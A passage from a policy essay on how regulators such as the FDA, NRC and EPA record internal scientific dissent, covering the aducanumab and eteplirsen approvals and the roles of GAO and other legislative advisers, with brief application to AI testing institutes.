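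The FDA quietly suspended publication of the letters in April, shortly after the petition. The health department confirmed this to Fierce Biotech in July, and days later the FDA posted 14 more letters, most of them about manufacturing. The FDA then told Fierce Biotech that it would continue publishing and had been improving how it reviewed and redacted letters. Marty Makary, the commissioner who started the policy, had left by then.

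On 12 November, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported signs that the FDA had again stopped publishing complete response letters. Any pause was brief. The FDA sent a letter to Summit Therapeutics about a lung cancer drug on 13 November, and another to Capricor Therapeutics about a muscular dystrophy treatment a week later. Both were on the agency's website by 2 December, according to *Watchdog Wednesday* (Hobbs, 2026). Summit had announced that the FDA wanted proof that patients lived longer, and that no approved treatment for the same patients had provided it. Hobbs took this as a hint that the agency had changed its standards, and advised companies to write press releases on the assumption that investors will soon read the letter too. A law firm's note to clients, *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response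 Letters ("CRLs")* (Debevoise, 2026), warns that incomplete statements may now lead to lawsuits.

If these warnings work, companies will disclose more and the gap that Lurie measured will shrink. The few cases above cannot show whether this has happened. To find out, someone would have to repeat the 2015 study on letters from 2026, which people outside the FDA can now do.

A policy that a commissioner can start and stop is hard for a legislature to rely on. The FDA has proposed a rule to make publication more secure and has asked Congress for explicit authority, so lawmakers can decide the matter themselves. In Pharmaceutical Online's *An Incomplete Response*, Josh Morrison, who runs the research advocacy group 1Day Sooner, expects the letters to come up when Congress renews the fees that drug companies pay the agency. That renewal is due by the end of September 2027.

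Congress could borrow a European approach to redaction, described in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). The European Medicines Agency makes companies justify each redaction they want but keeps the final decision, and when it refuses a drug it usually publishes an explanation for the public. Gabriela Lenarczyk of the University of Copenhagen and her co-authors want the FDA to adopt a similar procedure and a publication deadline, and to write a short, neutral summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable. A legislator could read such a summary quickly, but someone at the agency would have to choose what went into it.

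Even a complete rejection letter gives the agency's position, which its reviewers may not share. In 2025 the FDA rejected a melanoma treatment from Replimune. BioSpace's *FDA Drops Another Cache of Heavily Redacted Rejection Letters* reports that 22 experts involved in the trial disputed the agency's reasons, and that some analysts suspected political interference by a senior official. The published letter could not show whether the reviewers had agreed with it. If superiors overrule sceptical reviewers and approve a drug, the FDA issues no rejection letter, so the reviewers' objections have to appear somewhere else, such as in the briefing document.

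### The joint document on aducanumab

Aducanumab, which Biogen sold as Aduhelm, is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen tested it in two large trials of the same design, Study 301 and Study 302. In March 2019 Biogen stopped both because an independent committee found they were unlikely to succeed. Later data from Study 302 showed that patients on the high dose declined 22 per cent more slowly than patients on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. But in Study 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on the placebo.

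That June, officials from the FDA's neurology office agreed to analyse the data jointly with Biogen. The office's director, Billy Dunn, thought that Study 302 might be "a home run". The agency's statisticians disagreed, and in September 2019 their reviewer told colleagues that the trials had not produced the substantial evidence of effectiveness that the law requires. From about October, after raising their concerns, the statisticians received no more invitations to the working group.

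Before the advisory committee met in November 2020, the FDA and Biogen wrote a single briefing document. The agency had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. A joint document can save the panel from reading the same trial results twice, and it works well enough when the agency's staff agree, but here they did not. The statisticians first saw a draft two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had begun writing. Dunn decided in October that he could not settle the dispute without delaying the meeting.

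The FDA posted the document on 4 November. In the agency's part of the main text, the neurology office called the results of Study 302 "exceptionally persuasive". The statistical reviewer, Tristan Massie, argued in an appendix that Study 301 contradicted Study 302 and that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. Biogen's shares rose 44 per cent that day, which suggests that investors read the document as favourable to the drug.

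Two days later the panel of 11 experts voted as follows.

| Question to the panel | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
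| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In the first of its questions, the FDA told panel members to set aside the trial that had failed, and several of them objected at the meeting. The panel still rejected the case for the drug, but a lawmaker who saw only the tally might not notice how much the wording of the questions had favoured it.

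In April 2021 a council of senior FDA officials also advised against ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen that it was considering accelerated approval, a separate procedure for serious diseases. It allows approval before a company has shown that patients do better, if the drug changes something "reasonably likely" to predict that they will. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid as that predictor and approved aducanumab on 7 June. It had never asked the panel whether less amyloid would mean slower decline. Three panel members resigned in protest.

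### What the House investigation found

Staff of the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, both then under Democratic chairs, spent 18 months on the case and reviewed more than 500,000 pages. The committees reported in December 2022 that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantial email exchanges in one year. Nobody knows the full number because the agency did not keep complete records. The staff also found that the FDA had shown Biogen drafts of the agency's replies to the company's arguments, and that on 9 October 2020 it had asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by the FDA for the agency's section into the company's section.

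Roll Call's *House report questions FDA's approval of Alzheimer's drug* (2022) records the FDA's response that its officials had acted appropriately and that it was already carrying out the recommendations. The agency can reasonably defend the amount of contact, because Alzheimer's patients had few treatments and an internal FDA review had found the collaboration unusual but not improper.

The joint document is harder to defend, because the same internal review concluded that it was "not an appropriate approach in this instance". The reviewers found that the document leaned towards approval and did not give the statisticians' view equal weight. They recommended that the FDA write joint documents only when its staff agree about the data. They finished on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval, but the public did not see their report until the committees obtained it. The committees' criticism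 of the document therefore does not depend on which party ran their investigation.

### What the joint document made harder to see

Massie's dissenting review was in the appendix, he spoke at the meeting, and the panel took his concerns seriously. One member, Caleb Alexander, compared the FDA's presentation to a television with the sound and picture out of sync. But the panel members were specialists who had the whole file and a day to ask questions. A legislator's aide who read only the first few pages would have learned that Biogen and the FDA both considered the evidence strong.

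That aide would have missed that the agency was divided. The passages under the FDA's name gave the neurology office's opinion, and the statisticians' contrary opinion looked like a technical supplement. Publishing two separate documents would not have been enough to fix this, since the neurology office might have written the agency's document alone. The agency would also have needed to state near the front that its statisticians disagreed, and why.

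The aide also could not have told who had written what. Readers compare a company's document with an agency's to get two independent readings of the same data. An FDA official drafted a paragraph that appeared as Biogen's, and Biogen saw the FDA's replies in advance, so any agreement between the two was weaker evidence than it seemed. Congressional investigators discovered this only through access to internal emails, long after the drug had gone on sale. The same problem can arise with system cards, the documents in which AI developers report a new model's tests and risks, if a developer summarises a government tester's findings in its own words.

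It is still unclear whether the neurology office was wrong about the science. In 2022 a trial of lecanemab, another antibody that removes amyloid, found that patients declined 27 per cent more slowly than those on a placebo, and the FDA fully approved lecanemab the following year. The result supports Dunn's view that clearing amyloid can help, although the benefit was modest and some patients had swelling or bleeding in the brain. It does not show that aducanumab works, because the two drugs bind to different forms of the protein. Biogen was supposed to test whether aducanumab works in a further trial, but in 2024 it stopped selling the drug and ended the trial early, saying it wanted to spend the money on other treatments.

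## Recording dissent inside an agency

Tristan Massie's objections to aducanumab became public because the officials in charge of the joint document included them in an appendix. Some agencies have a procedure for recorded dissent that leaves less to officials' discretion. An employee signs a disagreement, and the agency must file it and answer it. The dissenter may well lose, but a legislator who obtains the file can compare the objection with the reply.

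### The nuclear regulator's procedure

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, has an unusually detailed procedure for recording dissent. An employee who disagrees with a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has adopted can file a "differing professional opinion". A separate process, called non-concurrence, covers documents still in draft. Under the agency's directive (NRC, 2023), almost any employee or contractor may file an opinion. The main exceptions are the commissioners who head the agency, staff in confidential policy jobs, and lawyers arguing the case in question.

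The employee normally has to raise the matter with a supervisor first. If that fails, the employee sets out in writing what the agency's position is, what is wrong with it, how much it matters for safety and what could happen if the agency keeps it. The NRC does not accept anonymous opinions under this procedure, but a manager can file an opinion for an employee who wants to stay unnamed.

A programme manager checks that the opinion qualifies and sets up a panel, usually of three specialists, one of whom normally comes from a list the dissenter supplies. The chair is a senior official, usually from another office. Where possible, nobody on the panel helped form the disputed position. The panel and the dissenter agree on a short summary of the issues, and the review covers only those issues. Panel members should ignore the dissenter's qualifications and possible motives.

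The panel only advises. The head of the office that produced the disputed document normally makes the decision, and may have approved the document originally. A dissatisfied employee has 15 business days to appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations or, in some cases, to the commissioners, whose decision is final. In 2023 the agency aimed to decide an opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within 77, so an appealed dispute could take about eleven months even on schedule. In the meantime, the employee must carry out work based on the decision.

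The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the records internal while the case is open. Afterwards it puts the opinion, the panel's report, the decision and any appeal into a single file and keeps it for 30 years. The dissenter can ask the agency to publish the file, but the official who decided the case also decides how much to release. Outsiders can request it under freedom of information law. If the NRC has published a file and then invites public comments on a related document, its notice must mention the dissent. These rules don't affect employees' separate right to go to Congress.

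### An inspector at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the California coast. In 2011 the plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, reported that three nearby faults could shake the ground much harder than the plant's design assumed. Peck argued in a Differing Professional Opinion that the NRC's response had broken its own regulations and the plant's licence. He wanted the reactors to stay shut until the company showed that vital equipment could withstand the stronger shaking.

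Peck asked the NRC to publish his opinion, as did Senator Barbara Boxer and Representative Lois Capps, whose district included the plant. The agency had still not done so when Friends of the Earth, a campaign group opposed to the plant, circulated the opinion with a leaflet, *Document raises safety questions for Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant*. The agency published the full file in September 2014, with the executive director's decision against Peck. Internal emails in the NRC's *DPO Case File-DPO-2013-002* (2014) show staff hurrying to get the file online because they expected a lot of public interest that day.

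Because of the delay, the public saw Peck's side first. The leaflet quoted his demand that the reactors stay shut. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Diablo's Former Inspector Explains* adds that he had identified no immediate or significant safety issue. He argued that the plant was operating outside the terms of its licence, which eroded its safety margins. A senator who had read only the leaflet might have thought Peck considered the plant an imminent danger.

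The argument also continued after the file was published. In *Letter from Dr. Michael Peck to Senator Barbara Boxer*, Peck (2015) complained that the NRC had been more interested in justifying its past decisions than in addressing his points. But Boxer could now check that complaint against the agency's written reasons.

Members of Congress can also ask for all the dissents on a subject without needing to know who dissented, or whether anyone did. In September 2026 Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the NRC, wrote to its chairman about a presidential order to overhaul the agency's rules. The overhaul covers 47 regulations and includes a proposal to drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". In the letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked for every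 differing professional opinion and non-concurrence about these changes, with management's response to each. Because they were in the minority, they could not compel an answer.

### Eteplirsen and the FDA's dispute procedure

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Boys with the disease make almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells. They lose the ability to walk and usually die in their teens, twenties or thirties. Sarepta Therapeutics designed the drug eteplirsen to help about 13 per cent of these boys make a shortened form of the protein. When Sarepta applied for approval in 2015, the FDA had not yet approved any drug for Duchenne.

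Sarepta's first study had only 12 patients. A 2013 paper about it claimed a marked rise in dystrophin, which gave families hope. The FDA then asked three pathologists to reread the stored images without knowing each patient's treatment, and the results were much weaker. In April 2016 a panel of outside advisers voted 7 to 6 against granting eteplirsen accelerated approval, the procedure the FDA later used for aducanumab. Borio (2016) reports in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* that both sides in the agency came to regard the early findings as misleading.

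A second study produced better data, but they showed only a tiny effect. In 12 boys, 48 weeks of treatment raised dystrophin by an average of about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the normal level. Only one boy gained more than 1 per cent. The review team unanimously opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, overruled the team in July 2016. Ellis Unger, the office director who would normally have signed the decision, appealed her decision.

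Unger (2016), in *Agency Scientific Dispute*, took care to list what he and Woodcock agreed on before explaining where they differed.

| Question | Woodcock | Unger |
|---|---|---|
| Is Duchenne a severe disease with no approved treatment? | Yes | Yes |
| Is dystrophin a suitable measure for judging a drug? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the second study show that eteplirsen raises dystrophin? | Yes | Yes |
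| Were the later data from the first study sound enough to rely on? | Yes, despite their flaws | No |
| Is so small a rise "reasonably likely" to help patients? | Yes | No |

The decision depended on the last row. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that Unger thought dystrophin would have to reach about 10 per cent of normal to change the course of the disease, while Woodcock rejected any such minimum. Nobody had established one, so Unger's figure was partly a judgement too. Congress wrote the "reasonably likely" standard into law in 2012 without defining the phrase. A legislator who read the appeal would therefore have found a question that Congress could settle by stating how much evidence it wanted.

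The drug centre's dispute procedure ended with the centre's director, Woodcock, so Unger's appeal went to a board chaired by Luciana Borio, the FDA's acting chief scientist. The board could only examine whether the centre had considered the evidence and given Unger a proper hearing. It concluded that the centre had done both, but encouraged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science himself or convene experts to do so.

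Califf deferred to Woodcock. He later explained that he "didn't think a political appointee should be delving into individual product decisions", according to BioCentury's *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision* (2016). This principle usually protects reviewers from politics, but here it left the final word with Woodcock, whose decision Unger was challenging.

The FDA published the memoranda with the approval that September, so the public could read Unger's case, Woodcock's reply and Borio's account of the pressure on both. Patients' groups had met the review team repeatedly, at Woodcock's direction. Members of Congress had written to the agency, many of them urging approval. Woodcock told the board that she had leaned towards approval since 2014. She argued that rejecting a drug that works is also a mistake, and one that harms patients. She also worried that without approval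 Sarepta would run short of money to keep studying eteplirsen and similar drugs. This concern links patients' interests to Sarepta's, and a lawmaker could not have weighed it without seeing the memorandum.

The appeal did not change the decision. It was also hard on the staff. One reviewer spoke to the board only on condition of anonymity and said that at least two colleagues had left or were leaving. But the record remained useful. The FDA had required Sarepta to run a further trial to confirm that the drug helped patients, and Citeline's *With Sarepta's Vyondys, US FDA Staff Saw Opportunity To Right Perceived Wrongs* describes a senior official's later complaint that the company had not run it on time. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that such a trial be under way before granting accelerated approval.

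### The EPA's new-chemicals staff

Unger's managers disagreed with his review but left it intact. Scientists in the EPA's new-chemicals programme alleged that their managers changed the assessments themselves.

A company that wants to sell a new chemical in the US must first notify the EPA, which normally has 90 days to decide whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk. In June 2021 four of the scientists who assessed these risks complained to the agency's inspector general, an independent investigator who reports to both the agency head and Congress. PEER filed the complaint for them and asked a House subcommittee to investigate. A fifth scientist also complained.

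EPA scientists said that managers had pressed them to delete evidence of cancer, miscarriage and neurological harm from chemical assessments, and had sometimes deleted it themselves, according to a ProPublica article republished by Truthout as *EPA Scientists Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals During Trump Admin*. E&E News' *Watchdog slams EPA for retaliation on chemical reviews* reports that managers called the scientists "too conservative".

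An assessor who treats every suspected hazard as proven may keep off the market a chemical that is safer than the one it would replace. A manager who thinks an assessor is being too cautious can write down why the evidence is weak and sign the explanation. If the manager deletes the hazard instead, later readers cannot tell that anyone suspected it.

The EPA announced changes in October 2021, including a new internal body to advise on disputed scientific questions in the programme. But agency officials denied retaliating. They told the inspector general that they had judged one scientist on overall performance, including the ability to meet deadlines for new chemicals, according to Federal News Network's *EPA scientists retaliated against over chemical safety disagreements, watchdog finds*. Managers are entitled to enforce a legal deadline, but a scientist who refuses to remove a hazard from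 an assessment will probably also finish late, so a poor rating for lateness can punish the refusal.

The EPA Office of Inspector General published five partly redacted reports in September 2024, one for each scientist, and summarised them in its *Report of Investigation* (2024). Investigators found that managers had retaliated against three of the five: Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher and William Irwin. The retaliation included poor performance reviews, a reassignment and the denial of an award. It violated the agency's scientific-integrity policy in all three cases and the Whistleblower Protection Act in one.

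These findings are strong evidence of how managers treated people who disagreed with them. They do not establish which chemicals were dangerous, because the five investigations examined retaliation, not toxicology. They also came more than three years after the first complaint, by which time companies could have been selling the disputed chemicals for years. A legislator who wanted to know about a particular chemical would have needed the versions of its assessment from before and after the manager's edits.

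In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the EPA's inspector general, Sean O'Donnell, and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Lynn Dekleva left the American Chemistry Council, the industry's main trade association, to oversee the new-chemicals programme, which she had helped run in Trump's first term. Her work for the trade association gives Congress a reason to ask for the drafts of later assessments.

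### Who decides what counts as good science

Many US government agencies have scientific-integrity policies like the one the EPA managers broke. They generally protect staff who disagree and forbid officials to suppress or distort findings. On 23 May 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, that required agencies to revive the policies they had on 19 January 2021, at the end of his first term, and then update them.

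Dissent is still formally protected. The order requires agencies to provide for dissenting viewpoints and to protect employees from attempts to stop others considering alternative scientific opinions. The EPA's 2012 policy, which was in force in January 2021, also covered differing scientific opinions. The managers' conduct towards Phillips, Gallagher and Irwin would therefore still be a breach.

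The larger change is in who decides whether a breach has happened. President Biden had told agencies to put a senior career employee in charge of scientific integrity. Trump's order has a "senior appointee" handle alleged violations (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2025). *Executive Order 'Restoring Gold Standard Science'* (2025), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, points out that this political appointee can decide when findings need correcting and can have staff disciplined. If a manager deleted a cancer finding today, the toxicologist would have to complain to an appointee of the administration the manager serves. The manager could also accuse the toxicologist of exaggerating the hazard, and the same appointee would decide.

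The administration argues that government scientists had themselves bent science to political ends. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), the order requires agencies to share data, acknowledge uncertainty and be open about how likely their scenarios are. The order gives the fair example of a National Marine Fisheries Service opinion about the endangered North Atlantic right whale, which was based on worst-case assumptions that the agency itself thought were very likely wrong. A federal appeals court had rejected this approach. The order is right to make officials disclose such assumptions, but a career official could enforce that rule as well as a political appointee could.

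Daniel (2025), in *'Gold Standard Science' Plans Emphasize Existing Agency Efforts*, found that agencies' plans mostly continued or expanded what they already did. A year later, two articles on the blog of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the administration's science policies, described more damage. Barbati-Dajches (2026), in *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, argued that the order and the way agencies had applied it had weakened protections across the government. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression*, said that agencies had cited the standard to justify removing scientific information from public view. Congress could test these claims by asking each agency how many complaints its appointee had received, who had made them and how each one ended.

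### Delay and lawsuits

Managers object that formal dissent is slow. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said in Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) that many of the disputes were "not all that safety significant" and that the agency did not want to spend years on them. Congress also told the NRC, in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, to keep a dissent's effect on schedules in proportion to its importance for safety. Participants in a workshop on the agency's culture discussed the problem too, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) favours hearing differing views without letting them take up a disproportionate share of resources.

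In March 2026 the NRC cut its target time for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Staff who work on a case now set aside their other duties, and the agency first checks whether it has already answered the same point. Two trials of the faster process, both on non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 days, compared with 59 in the past.

These are reasonable savings, but the original problem was small. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff use the two procedures about ten times. The new target is also much shorter than the 75 business days that the 2023 directive allowed for the panel's report alone. Two quick trials cannot show whether reviewers will have time to test a difficult claim about earthquakes. The NRC also now ranks each dispute by safety significance at the start to decide how much effort it deserves. That works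 badly when the significance is itself in dispute, which may happen when an inspector thinks the agency has underestimated a risk.

Delay can harm the public as well as the company. Unger's appeal took two months, and if eteplirsen works, some boys lost muscle while they waited. If it doesn't work, the wait spared patients weekly infusions that would not have helped them. An agency can reduce the harm from delay by setting a firm deadline for its answer, or by issuing its decision without waiting and publishing the dissent alongside it.

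Opponents of a project can also use a dissent in court. A copy of Peck's letter to Boxer became an exhibit in a legal filing about Diablo Canyon. The NRC plans for this. It may have to tell a licensing board about a relevant dissent, and its lawyers can help a dissenter whom the board calls as a witness. Managers may reasonably fear that a litigant will quote the objection and leave out the reply, and staff who share that fear may write less candidly.

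A dissent can help an agency win in court if the agency has answered it well. American courts generally ask whether an agency considered the important evidence and explained its choice, not whether every employee agreed. King said that open debate leads to "a better, more defensible" decision. A dissent that emerges without an answer hurts the agency more, which is a reason to publish the whole file promptly.

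### Dissent at AI testing bodies

It is unclear whether AISI, CAISI or the EU AI Office has a procedure like the NRC's for testers who disagree with their own institution. General rules for staff cover some of what such a procedure would.

A British civil servant who is told to do something that breaches the Civil Service Code can complain to a nominated officer, and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. An AISI tester could do this if a manager ordered a misleading account of a test, but not over an honest disagreement about what the test meant. Britain has a strong form of recorded dissent for spending. A permanent secretary who considers a plan improper, unworkable or poor value can refuse to proceed without a written order from the minister, and Parliament's auditors receive a copy. A tester cannot demand such an order before a minister repeats a company's safety claim.

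CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, so the "gold standard" order applies to its engineers. The order promises room for dissent and has a senior appointee handle violations. At the EU AI Office, Article 21a of the Staff Regulations lets officials object in writing to an instruction they consider irregular or likely to cause serious difficulties. The superior must reply in writing, and the official can take the matter one level higher. The Regulations do not require anyone to send the signed objection or reply to the European Parliament.

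An AI institute that copied the NRC's dissent process would need to run it faster than the NRC did before 2026, because a company may release a model within weeks of giving testers access. The institute would also have to protect what companies share in confidence. A tester could file a full dissent for the institute and a short version, without technical details, for a committee to read. The short version would state what the company claims, what the tester found, and why the institute disagrees with the tester.

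## Auditors and the legislature's own advisers

An engineer who files a signed dissent argues the case alone. Officials can also give the facts to the legislature's auditors or advisers, who draw their own conclusion and publish it under their institution's name.

Suppose a US senator asks the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whether government testers get enough time with new AI models. GAO notifies the testers' agency, collects its records and interviews its staff. It checks the facts with managers and sends them a draft, usually allowing 7 to 30 days for comments. The published report includes the agency's objections and GAO's assessment of them. An engineer at CAISI might not get clearance to tell the senator that voluntary testing is failing. But the engineer can give GAO the dates on which each model arrived and went on sale, and GAO can work out how long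 the testers had and recommend a law. The White House cannot rewrite the report as it rewrote Hansen's testimony, because GAO is part of the legislature.

In return, the official gives up control. GAO and the senator choose the question, so a worrying result that doesn't bear on it may never appear in the report. According to GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018), the agency's comments on a draft should take a single position, which will normally be the managers'. The agency's liaison also helps arrange meetings, so managers may well know who spoke to the auditors.

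### What each body can demand to see

Agencies must give GAO internal emails, drafts, advice written before a decision, and companies' confidential data. GAO has to protect this material as carefully as the agency would. If an agency withholds a record, GAO's head, the Comptroller General, writes to the agency head, who has 20 days to respond. The Comptroller General can then report the refusal to the president and Congress and, after another 20 days, sue. The president or the director of OMB can block a lawsuit over internal deliberations by certifying that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

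GAO could therefore read a developer's unpublished test results in CAISI's files, but it could not normally demand them from the developer, because its access to private organisations mostly depends on whether they receive federal money.

GAO must be nonpartisan in its work, but it can criticise and recommend. It gives first priority to work that Congress orders in laws or committee reports, second priority to requests from party leaders and from the chairs and senior minority members of committees, and lower priority to requests from other members. This helps the minority party. For example, the two Democrats who asked the nuclear regulator for its dissents could ask GAO to investigate, and their request would have the same priority as a chair's.

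The Congressional Research Service has much weaker powers. It answers members' questions in confidence, and its director counted more than 57,000 requests from congressional offices in a year (Newlen, 2024, *Statement of Robert Randolph Newlen*). It can compel an agency to hand over records only when a committee authorises it to act as the committee's agent, and otherwise it relies on goodwill. Newlen said that some agencies had ignored its requests, told it to use freedom of information law like any member of the public, or demanded to know which office was asking. In September 2024 the House passed a bill to widen the service's access to data, according to FedScoop's *House passes bill to improve Congressional Research Service data access*.

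The law requires the service to work "without partisan bias". Its managers and analysts have argued for years about what that means. The R Street Institute's *The struggle between objectivity vs. neutrality continues at the Congressional Research Service* describes a 2004 instruction that analysts should appear neutral, setting out one side and then the other. A former analyst, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Behind the Scenes at the Congressional Research Service*, objected that the law does not require neutral conclusions. The analysts have the better argument on technical questions. In the invented case where the model helped with an attack in 31 of 200 attempts, a useful briefing would say that the results contradict the company's claim.

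Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), founded in 1989, writes short briefings for members of both Houses but does not recommend policies. Its advisers interview researchers, companies, campaigners and officials, and outside experts review the drafts. POST has no legal power to demand documents, so an AISI tester could tell it only what the institute was willing to release. The National Audit Office, which audits government departments for Parliament, has a legal right to see their documents, and its head decides what to investigate without waiting for a request. It may not question the merits of a policy's objectives, but it could examine whether AISI was meeting its objectives.

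The European Parliament has a panel known as STOA, from its original name, Science and Technology Options Assessment. Its members are legislators, who choose the subjects and commission many of the studies from outside researchers. The studies often end with policy options. The panel cannot force the EU AI Office to open its files.

### GAO and the chemical database

In March 2008 GAO completed a report on the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), a database of the EPA's scientific assessments of more than 540 chemicals. A typical assessment identifies the diseases a chemical may cause and estimates how much a person can take in each day for a lifetime without appreciable harm. The assessment does not set a legal limit, but regulators often start from it when they decide how clean water or soil must be. A stricter estimate can therefore be expensive for whoever released the chemical.

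Sometimes the government itself could face higher costs, as the Department of Defense could for cleaning up contaminated land. From 2004, it and other departments reviewed the EPA's draft assessments in a process run by OMB. The EPA had to satisfy OMB that it had dealt with their comments before sending a draft to outside experts, and again before publishing the final version. GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2008) gives annual figures, which add up as follows.

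| Fiscal years | Staff | Drafts sent to OMB | Assessments completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 8, rising to 13 | None | 26 |
| 2004–2007 | 27, rising to 37 | 38 | 12 |

The programme had nearly four times as many staff on average in the second period but completed fewer than half as many assessments. GAO attributed this partly to OMB's process, finding that most completed reviews had added at least six months, but also to the growing complexity of the science and the EPA's own decisions to wait for new research. One unusually productive year, 2003, also raises the earlier period's figure.

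Delays led to further delays because scientists had to redo old work as new studies appeared. Of the 70 assessments in progress in December 2007, 48 had taken more than five years. In 1989, the EPA had withdrawn its cancer assessment of trichloroethylene, a common solvent that contaminates groundwater. It did not publish a replacement until 2011, when it concluded that the solvent causes cancer in humans.

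OMB regarded the departments' comments as internal and would not release them, so a senator could not tell whether the Department of Defense had found a scientific error or was trying to avoid paying to clean up its bases. OMB also ordered the EPA to abandon five assessments of short-term exposure, which the agency had begun partly to help it enforce the Clean Air Act. In November 2007 EPA officials told a board of scientific advisers that OMB had not explained the order. GAO included the officials' account in a report to Senator Barbara Boxer, who had published Gerberding's missing pages.

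The EPA complained that the draft report misrepresented its productivity and openness. GAO changed the title and clarified that it was criticising the assessment process and had not evaluated the assessments' scientific quality. OMB disagreed that the comments should be public. Departments may well be franker in private, but that is a better reason to protect policy advice than to protect objections to a toxicity estimate, which other scientists could check.

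GAO released the report on 29 April 2008 and testified to Boxer's committee the same day. By then the EPA had issued a revised process. Later that year, GAO told Congress in *EPA Science* that the revision made the assessments even less credible and timely. In January 2009 GAO added the EPA's control of toxic chemicals to its list of high-risk government activities. Congress held hearings but did not write the programme into law.

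In 2009, under a new administration, the EPA took over OMB's review of drafts and began publishing other agencies' comments, changes that a later GAO report praised, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS*. The new president might have made these changes anyway, but GAO had identified a specific fault for Congress and the EPA to correct.

### IRIS in 2026

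Because no law required the EPA to run IRIS, a later administration could dismantle it without asking Congress. ProPublica reports that the agency reassigned most of the programme's scientists and withheld a finished report on PFNA, a long-lasting industrial chemical. Republican bills to stop the EPA using IRIS assessments in its rules did not come to a vote in 2025. On 27 April 2026, Fotouhi gave the work to the EPA offices that write regulations and told them to review past decisions based on IRIS (*Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments*, 2026). The old assessments remain online with a disclaimer.

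Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy head, argued that IRIS scientists made a cautious assumption at each step and that the combined effect could be absurd. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospital suppliers use to sterilise equipment and that the human body also produces. Critics had said that the IRIS value was at least 10,000 times lower than natural levels in the body. However, the two technical choices Fotouhi identified made the value at most five times too strict. A value based on the extra cancer risk from inhaling a gas can also be below the natural level without being wrong, because the natural level may carry some risk too.

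He had a stronger argument about who should make such choices. How large a safety margin to use is partly a policy question, and different laws require different margins. The EPA's pesticide office already did its own toxicity assessments. But GAO noted in its review of IRIS that the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had recommended keeping scientific assessments separate from decisions about what to do. If one office both estimates the danger and writes the rule, a legislator may find it hard to tell whether the cost of the rule influenced the estimate.

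Bloomberg Government's *Industry Group Seeks to End Use of Certain EPA Toxicity Values* (2026) reports that the American Chemistry Council called for the end of IRIS two months before the memo. Fotouhi had also been a lawyer for a company that uses ethylene oxide, though the EPA says he has complied with ethics rules. Neither fact shows that he is wrong about the science. The National Academies themselves once criticised the organisation and clarity of IRIS reviews, but later reported "significant progress".

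### Options without a recommendation

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because some members felt they relied too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* quotes a senator's 1963 complaint that committees took advice from "the very scientists who have conceived the program". The complaint implied that officials, like companies, could have an interest in a technology.

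Six Democrats and six Republicans sat on the board that governed OTA. Committee chairs could request a study for themselves or for the minority. Agencies had to supply information, and the board could issue subpoenas. The law barred OTA from running laboratories or test facilities.

For a major assessment, OTA's staff consulted a panel of outside experts and interested groups, often including industry, and had others review the drafts. The report set out the evidence and the likely effects of each option open to Congress, without recommending one. OTA could still contradict an industry. In 1983, when firms were selling lie detector tests to employers for screening employees, OTA reported that research had not established the tests' validity for that purpose. It left the decision on whether to ban them to Congress, which in 1988 barred most private employers from using them.

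The office also had to be careful about choosing its own subjects. *Office of Technology Assessment*, an encyclopedia article, says that the office's second director tried to set a broader agenda, annoyed the board and lasted barely a year. His successor returned to answering committees' requests.

In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which had about 200 staff and a budget of $22 million. The Foundation for American Innovation attributes the closure to a pledge to cut congressional staff. Critics also said that OTA was slow, that some of its reports were biased, and that other bodies could do its job. Supporters replied that no other body did the same work for Congress.

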